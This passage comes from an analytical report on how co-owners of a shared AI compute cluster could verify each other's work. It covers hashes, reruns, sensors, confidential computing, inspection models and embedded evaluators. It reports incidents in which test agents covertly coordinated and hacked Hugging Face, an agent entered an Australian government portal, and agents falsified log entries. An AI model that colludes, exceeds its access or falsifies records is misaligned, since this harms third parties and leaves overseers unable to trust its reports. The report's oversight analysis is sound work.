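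Nvidia, Google and Huawei have all built or announced versions of this feature. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. But Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break into current versions, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips could withstand a well-resourced state. A company might accept that risk for an ordinary test, but relying on the feature to protect its best model from a hostile government would be rash.

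A related feature, secure boot, lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could then log every job. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could eventually give the clearest view of what the chips do, but the partners would have to trust the chipmakers and might have to replace chips that weren't secure enough.

Others propose adding a separate guarantee processor beside each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant case. It could compare the chip's memory with the declared job and report whether they matched. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses how rival states could trust such a device. They could design it together and explain every choice to each other. Alternatively, each side could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if their results differed. A second processor might raise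 the extra cost from 5 per cent to 10 per cent, though the paper gives these figures only as an illustration.

They would also have experts take apart about one device in every 1,000. If somebody had tampered with 1,000 devices, the experts would have a 63 per cent chance of examining at least one of them, by the same formula as for random reruns. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that one version could be ready in less than two years and then added to existing chips.

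Mathematical proofs would not require a trusted facility or a special chip. A would publish a proof that a model with certain hidden weights gave a particular answer, and anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights. *Seal, Then Sample* applied this method to Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, by proving 5 of the calculation's 163 sections, chosen at random. An ordinary processor checked the proof in 46 seconds, but producing the answer and its proof took 13.9 hours, a rate of fewer than two answers a day.

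| Check | How far it has got | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of records | In everyday use in computing | Storage for the records |
| Exact reruns of inference | Working software, tested on open models | From almost nothing to 17% more time per token with the newest methods |
| Exact reruns of training | Shown publicly on a small model; used by DeepSeek | About five times the normal cost, or very little according to DeepSeek |
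| Jointly trusted rerun facility | Proposal | A small, heavily guarded cluster |
| Power sensors | Laboratory tests on single chips | Probes, and staff to investigate alarms |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Proposal based on existing technology | Less freedom to move jobs |
| Fingerprinting of all traffic | Design with a small simulation | A few engineers for some months, for a demonstration |
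| Confidential computing | On the market; one pilot for safety tests | Possibly new chips, if rivals are to trust them |
| Guarantee processors | Proposal | Perhaps 5–10% extra |
| Mathematical proofs | Research prototype | Hours for each answer |

### What A could prove at each level

At level 1, A could prove today how much computing it uses, because the operator already measures chip-hours. If A wanted to hide when each job ran, the operator could give B only a monthly total.

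Level 2 is achievable for large jobs. Sensors could support A's claim that a block of chips ran only inference, and a few hundred reruns could confirm that A described most of its work correctly. Neither would show B how A trains its models. But the partners would first need to test the sensors on a real cluster and build the facility.

Hashes could solve one of the main problems at level 3, which is proving that the model A submits for testing is the one it uses. The facility would hash A-7's weights when A finished training, when C tested the model, and whenever it reran one of A-7's answers to customers. If the hashes matched, C would know, without seeing the weights, that it had tested the model customers were using.

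At level 4, the facility would have to read the files on the partners' behalf. This works for questions a program can answer reliably, such as whether two results match. But nobody has a reliable program for finding hidden instructions, so a verdict of "none found" would leave C with much the same doubts.

Proving that a job had an acceptable purpose is also much harder than proving what ran. Suppose a rerun confirms that somebody asked A-7 to find the security holes in a program, and that A-7 listed six. The calculation is the same whether the person owned the program or wanted to break into it. To tell the difference, a checker would have to know who owned the program, who received the list and what they did with it, and the computation includes none of that. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about rules in general: a developer can stay below a limit on computing or a test score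 and still build something the limit was meant to prevent.

The partners could have a program answer part of this question. For example, they could forbid anyone to use A-7 to look for weaknesses in C's government networks. A program in the facility could then search the logs for the names of those networks and report only the number of matches. But C's own security staff might use A-7 to test the same networks, so somebody would still have to read the matching requests and decide which were attacks.

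## Who could look inside on the partners' behalf, and would secrecy empty the oversight?

Whoever reads those requests will learn about A's business as well as about a possible attack. They may see which companies use A-7, what software those companies are writing and where A-7 gives poor answers. C needs somebody to read the requests, but A needs that person not to tell B what they reveal about its business.

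Arms control negotiators have long faced the same difficulty. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states often refuse inspections because inspectors checking for compliance would also see things that could help an enemy. This helps explain why states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though both sides would save money. Fear of cheating is not a full explanation, because a state could prove its honesty by letting the other side's inspectors in.

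### What a partner must show, and what it costs

A deal must let inspectors see enough that the risk of being caught outweighs the gain from cheating. But they must not learn so much that their own side would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal. If deterring cheating requires more openness than the inspected side can safely allow, no deal is possible.

In a slightly simplified form of the model, a partner has no reason to cheat if

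[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret project succeeds within a month, after which everyone knows about it. τ is the chance that monitoring exposes the project if it hasn't succeeded. G is what success would be worth, k is the project's monthly cost, and S is the value of the deal, which the cheat loses if the project is discovered.

Suppose A could secretly train a model for a hostile operation, with a 10 per cent chance of success each month. The project would cost €10 million a month, success would be worth €500 million, and A would lose €100 million in benefits from the partnership if the others found out. (All these figures are invented.) The right side is then €40 million, and the left side is €10 million plus τ times €90 million, so monitoring would need at least a one-in-three chance of exposing the project each month. If success were worth €1 billion, it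 would need at least an 89 per cent chance.

Chip-hour totals and power sensors might be enough for one in three, but to reach 89 per cent, somebody would probably have to read A's code and data. If B's engineers read them, they might learn methods worth more to B than the whole partnership, so A would refuse to let them in. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that their main results also hold when both sides can cheat, as A and B can.

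The model may even be too optimistic when applied to companies. In the model, a state exploits what its inspectors saw by going to war or building up its own weapons, and either one ends the deal. But B could copy A's training method on its own private computers and remain a partner, because A might never find out.

Oversight and secrecy conflict most when evidence of cheating is kept with other secrets. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships without inspections, because spies could watch a battleship during the years it took to build. They reached no such agreement on aircraft or armies. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how poorly it had prepared for war. On a shared cluster, the operator can count chip-hours without opening a file. Inspecting training data could expose other secrets, as inspecting Britain's war preparations could have, because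 the examples that might hide an instruction are mixed with examples that A paid for and wants to keep from B.

Refusals are also hard to interpret. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors. The office that concealed the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and he feared that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow him. Recordings of his meetings support this account of his motives, though Coe and Vaynman have fewer internal records for the Soviet Union. American officials mostly took his obstruction as a sign of guilt. If A refused to open a file, C would be similarly unsure what A was protecting.

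In their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to use a sensor at one factory that would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Technical checks that report only whether a workload is allowed would use the same idea.

An intermediary can check for B what no sensor can detect. It could read A's files and tell B only whether A had kept the rules, which would make a violation more likely to be caught without revealing A's methods to B. A would still risk a leak. If its methods were worth €500 million and had a 1 per cent chance of leaking each year, A's expected loss would be €5 million a year, which it might accept for the benefits of the cluster.

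Coe and Vaynman describe two reasons a state may reject an intermediary. It may suspect that the intermediary favours the other side and would keep quiet about cheating. Or it may fear that the other side will plant spies among the inspectors, as the United States reportedly did in Iraq.

### A partner, the operator or an inspector

These fears apply differently to the people who might examine a job on the cluster.

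| Who looks | What they could see | Whom they might favour | What could keep them discreet |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, a rival partner | Whatever A opens, with the expertise to understand it | B's own products | A contract, and a small team that takes no part in B's research |
| C, a government partner | The same files, perhaps with fewer experts | C's own companies or intelligence services | Secrecy laws and limits on who may read the files |
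| The operator | Chip-hours, power use and traffic volumes; files only if A permits it | The partner that pays most, or the operator itself | Employment contracts, penalties and a ban on taking orders from one partner |
| An independent inspector | Files at the cluster and the operator's records | Whoever pays the inspector or decides whether to invite it back | Secrecy agreements, no shares in the partners, and a waiting period before working for a rival |

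B's engineers would be the quickest to recognise a suspicious training run, because they do similar work. But they could not forget a good method after reading about it. C sells no AI products, so A might trust it more, though that could change if C's ministry of industry started supporting a company that does.

A confidential licence like the one in ITER's rules could let the operator read A's files. However, the operator would be a poor judge of its own mistakes. If its staff had given A access to C's chips, they would have a reason to call the missing hours a measuring error. An independent inspector could check the operator as well as the partners, though it would depend on the operator for many of its records. The partners could reduce both problems by having the operator only count chip hours and the inspector only read the partners' files.

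Four rival AI companies have already accepted the same evaluator. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report in 2026. It could read the models' chains of thought (the reasoning they write out before they act), and it reviewed non-public evidence. METR gave each company a private report. The companies could decide which of their non-public evidence METR published, but they had no editorial control over its public report.

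This is close to what A and B would need, because each company showed METR things it did not show the others. But METR was studying whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside a company. C would also want to know whether A's managers had ordered the harm, and those managers would have a much stronger reason to mislead the inspector.

### How chemical companies admit inspectors

International inspectors have visited private factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997, dealing with a similar overlap between ordinary and harmful work. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes but can also be turned into mustard gas. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states want to limit the military uses without giving up the civilian ones.

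Members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague declare plants that handle certain chemicals above set quantities, and the OPCW chooses which to inspect. It must give at least 48 hours' notice before visiting plants with the more sensitive commercial chemicals, such as thiodiglycol, and these visits normally last no more than 96 hours.

A member that suspects cheating can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters majority vote within 12 hours. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country, and must let the team inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of that arrival.

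The two sides then negotiate what the inspectors may see, under rules known as managed access. The inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can insist that samples be tested only for chemicals on the Convention's lists or the traces they leave. It can also ask the inspectors to choose a fixed number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. But if it hides something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that the item is unrelated to the accusation. The inspectors' report must assess how much access they got and whether it was enough.

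A could use these rules to protect its training program. It might cover the part that contains its best method and let the inspector choose 20 of 200 training steps to rerun. If the results matched, the inspector would have some evidence that the hidden part did what A claimed. The rule for samples is harder to copy, because chemists can test for each substance on a list of banned ones, but nobody has a list of the forms a hidden instruction might take.

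The Convention's confidentiality rules are also useful, though they have gaps. Inspectors may ask only for information they need, and must sign personal secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. Members can reject individual inspectors in advance, and a special commission considers disputes over leaks. But the Convention exempts the organisation from liability when its staff break confidentiality, so a company that lost a valuable process would have to seek compensation elsewhere. A would hardly accept this for methods worth hundreds of millions.

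The OPCW has carried out thousands of routine industrial inspections, which shows that companies can tolerate regular visits from outside inspectors. The evidence for challenge inspections is much weaker, since no member requested one in the Convention's first 25 years. There is therefore no proof that managed access can settle a serious accusation against a company determined to hide something.

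Some members also kept ways to limit inspections. A US law of 1998 lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and the Senate insisted that samples taken in the United States must not go to foreign laboratories. Companies had reason to welcome this restriction, because a sample can reveal how a factory makes its product, but it also prevents foreign inspectors from choosing a laboratory abroad to check the sample.

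### What outsiders saw after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI.

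Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Their report is the most detailed public account of what a frontier developer will show outsiders after something has gone wrong. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to an OpenAI model for their analysis.

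OpenAI gave the investigators about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and, eventually, about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. On a shared cluster, this would count as level 4 disclosure because the investigators read the contents of the work, but they did not get the model's weights or training data, which level 4 also covers.

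The investigators could not query the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model, so that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. METR had wanted more access, and according to The Decoder it asks that outside experts be able to run the models involved in such incidents and analyse their training data.

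OpenAI also set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. The agreed scope therefore excluded its agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training since May, and their break-ins to more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. A partner in a cluster could set similar limits to keep an inspector from examining the period that would embarrass it most.

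OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details of how it had trained and used the internal model. The investigators could say whether these cuts mattered, and they stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

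There were also more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for people to read in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. Other agents running the same model had taken part in the attack. The analysis agents made mistakes, and the investigators could not rule out that some had lied. About 7 per cent of the transcripts also contained entries that the original agents had falsified. The falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the case shows that even an honest company can hand over unreliable records.

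Wijk and colleagues also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They say this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and cuts, though they stand by their conclusions. An inspector of a shared cluster would feel the same pressure if A could decide whether to let the inspector return.

### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring outside evaluators into the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. On 29 September both companies joined Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia in signing a White House accord. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices.

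The accord is voluntary. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, how much they would see or who they would report to. These are the main questions for the partners in a cluster, because A's promise to work with an evaluator gives C little assurance if A can choose a friendly one and decide what to show it.

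Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals and some, such as details of its computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to study this material and publish their reasoned conclusions.

Six METR employees now have office space, company laptops and access to internal tools at Anthropic. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They may publish without approval, subject to limited cuts to protect information such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture.

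Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds architecture details from the evaluators because they may also work for other AI companies, but will generally try to share those details when they really matter. METR also keeps the team's work hidden from colleagues, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects. A and B could both use METR on these terms. A would probably lose little oversight by letting B withhold its architecture, because a hidden instruction would be in B's data and weights.

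Anthropic gives other evaluators less access than it gives METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers, and METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier may publish without permission but see less. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

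OpenAI announced its first four evaluators on 16 November. Apollo Research and Transluce examine models and the tests developers give them, and Goodfire studies how models work internally. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. The table compares three of the arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
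|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Material | Internal tools, roughly as for in-house risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Selected models, OpenAI's alignment tests and their results |
| Conversations | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Approved employees; Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking in substance to others | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
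| Publication | No approval needed; narrow categories of cuts | OpenAI may request cuts of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | No public results about models used only internally |

OpenAI's critics focus on these limits. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the evaluators' teams and chooses which staff they meet. A researcher cited in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols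 for disputes, conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but notes that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. For co-owners, this is the most important limitation, because an evaluator might find that A-7 never deceives its users and still miss an order from A's management to use it against C.

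An inspector of a cluster would want a right that Apollo Research has, to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right as essential. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something that OpenAI won't formally confirm and Apollo can't establish independently, Apollo isn't allowed to publish it. But Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

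Employees may still hesitate to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but the dispute alone could discourage others from volunteering information.

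Money can make evaluators less independent too. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and the two have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own funding. In a cluster, the partners could pay the inspector from a common fund, fixed for several years, so that A could not cut the inspector's budget after a bad report.

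Even a well-funded inspector with full access might not be able to predict how a model will behave. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn from tests what a model will do outside them.

### Two months before the company knew

Without an inspector, the partners would have to rely on what each reports about itself. For example, an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government portal in June 2026, which OpenAI learned in August and reported in September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the hacking of an Australian government website among a series of admissions that followed the attack on Hugging Face.

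There were two delays, with different causes. For about two months, OpenAI didn't know about the access, so it could not have reported it, however honest it was. Once it knew, it alone decided when to disclose the access, unless a law or contract set a deadline. It might have needed some of that time to confirm what had happened, but the Australians could not tell from outside whether it did.

A trained A-7 in a month. If A's agents attacked C's network in June and A discovered this in August, A could already have trained two more models, perhaps with the same fault. A duty to report within, say, three days of discovery would shorten only the delay between discovery and report. To shorten the delay between attack and discovery, somebody other than A would have to watch for unusual traffic, and the operator is best placed to do that.

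Outsiders also can't tell how many incidents a company has missed or kept secret. California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit against OpenAI that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has tested the claim yet, and the number may depend on what counts as an incident.

### How the partners could make inspection useless

A could comply with every rule and still show very little if the rules let it withhold anything it called secret. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". A determined company could fit most of its work under those headings. ITER's rules and the laws on AI disclosure also make exceptions for trade secrets.

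The partners could instead agree on a short list of exceptions before anyone runs a job, as Anthropic did with METR. They could add the Convention's rule that whoever hides something must prove the point another way. If A failed to do so, the operator could suspend the job until A and the inspector agreed. A would lose money while its chips stood idle, so it would have a reason to claim only the secrets it needed to protect.

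Inspection would also fail if A chose the records. On their first two visits to OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues worked with about 285 transcripts that the company had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they complained in a draft that the set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, including some they had already seen.

They then tested the new set by picking 100 messages at random from the message board and looking for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. This worked because the message board was a second record, separate from the transcripts. On a cluster, the inspector could pick hours at random from the operator's count in the same way.

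An inspector may also find misuse and be unable to tell anyone. SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish, and Transluce can't publish its results on OpenAI's internal models. These limits do less harm when only the public misses out. C would have a much stronger claim than the public to hear about misuse, because it owns part of the machine and may be the victim.

The partners could therefore agree in advance on a few messages that nobody may block. The inspector could report that a job matched its description, that it did not, or that the partner had refused access. The inspector could send these to all partners at once, so that A could not ask for changes first. A fuller report could follow after A had checked it for secrets.

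The hardest case to prevent is one in which all the partners would rather not know about cheating. If A and B both find inspections expensive and embarrassing, each might overlook the other's unexplained chip-hours in return for the same favour. Coe and Vaynman's theory is little help here, because it assumes that each side wants to catch the other cheating.

C could protect itself if a single partner had the right to demand an inspection and the others could not easily outvote it. The Convention gives its members such a right, but it is discouraging that they have gone so long without using it. A government may hesitate to accuse a trading partner, or fear an accusation in return. With random inspections, C would not have to decide whether to accuse A or B, because the inspector would visit both every month whether or not anyone suspected them.

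If C also kept quiet, perhaps because its own government wanted to misuse the cluster, an inspector who reported only to the partners could not help. The founders could require the inspector to publish how many jobs it had checked and how often a partner had refused access. The public would learn no trade secrets from those numbers, but would notice if the inspections stopped.

| Safeguard | Has anyone tried it? |
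|---|---|
| One evaluator for several competing companies | Yes, METR at four developers, to study the behaviour of AI agents |
| Access close to an employee's | Yes, at Anthropic since October 2026 |
| Publication without the company's approval | Agreed at Anthropic, with narrow exceptions |
| Public explanation of what the evaluator could not see | Yes, in the Hugging Face report; also agreed with Apollo Research |
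| Testing whether a company's sample is complete | Yes, in the Hugging Face investigation |
| Hiding secrets but proving compliance in another way | Part of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but unproven in a challenge inspection |
| One partner's right to demand an inspection | Part of the Convention, but unused in its first 25 years |
| Random inspections of private companies | Routine for chemical plants; a proposal for jobs on a shared cluster |
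| Verdicts that no partner can block | A proposal |
| Suspending a job when a partner can't justify its secrecy | A proposal |
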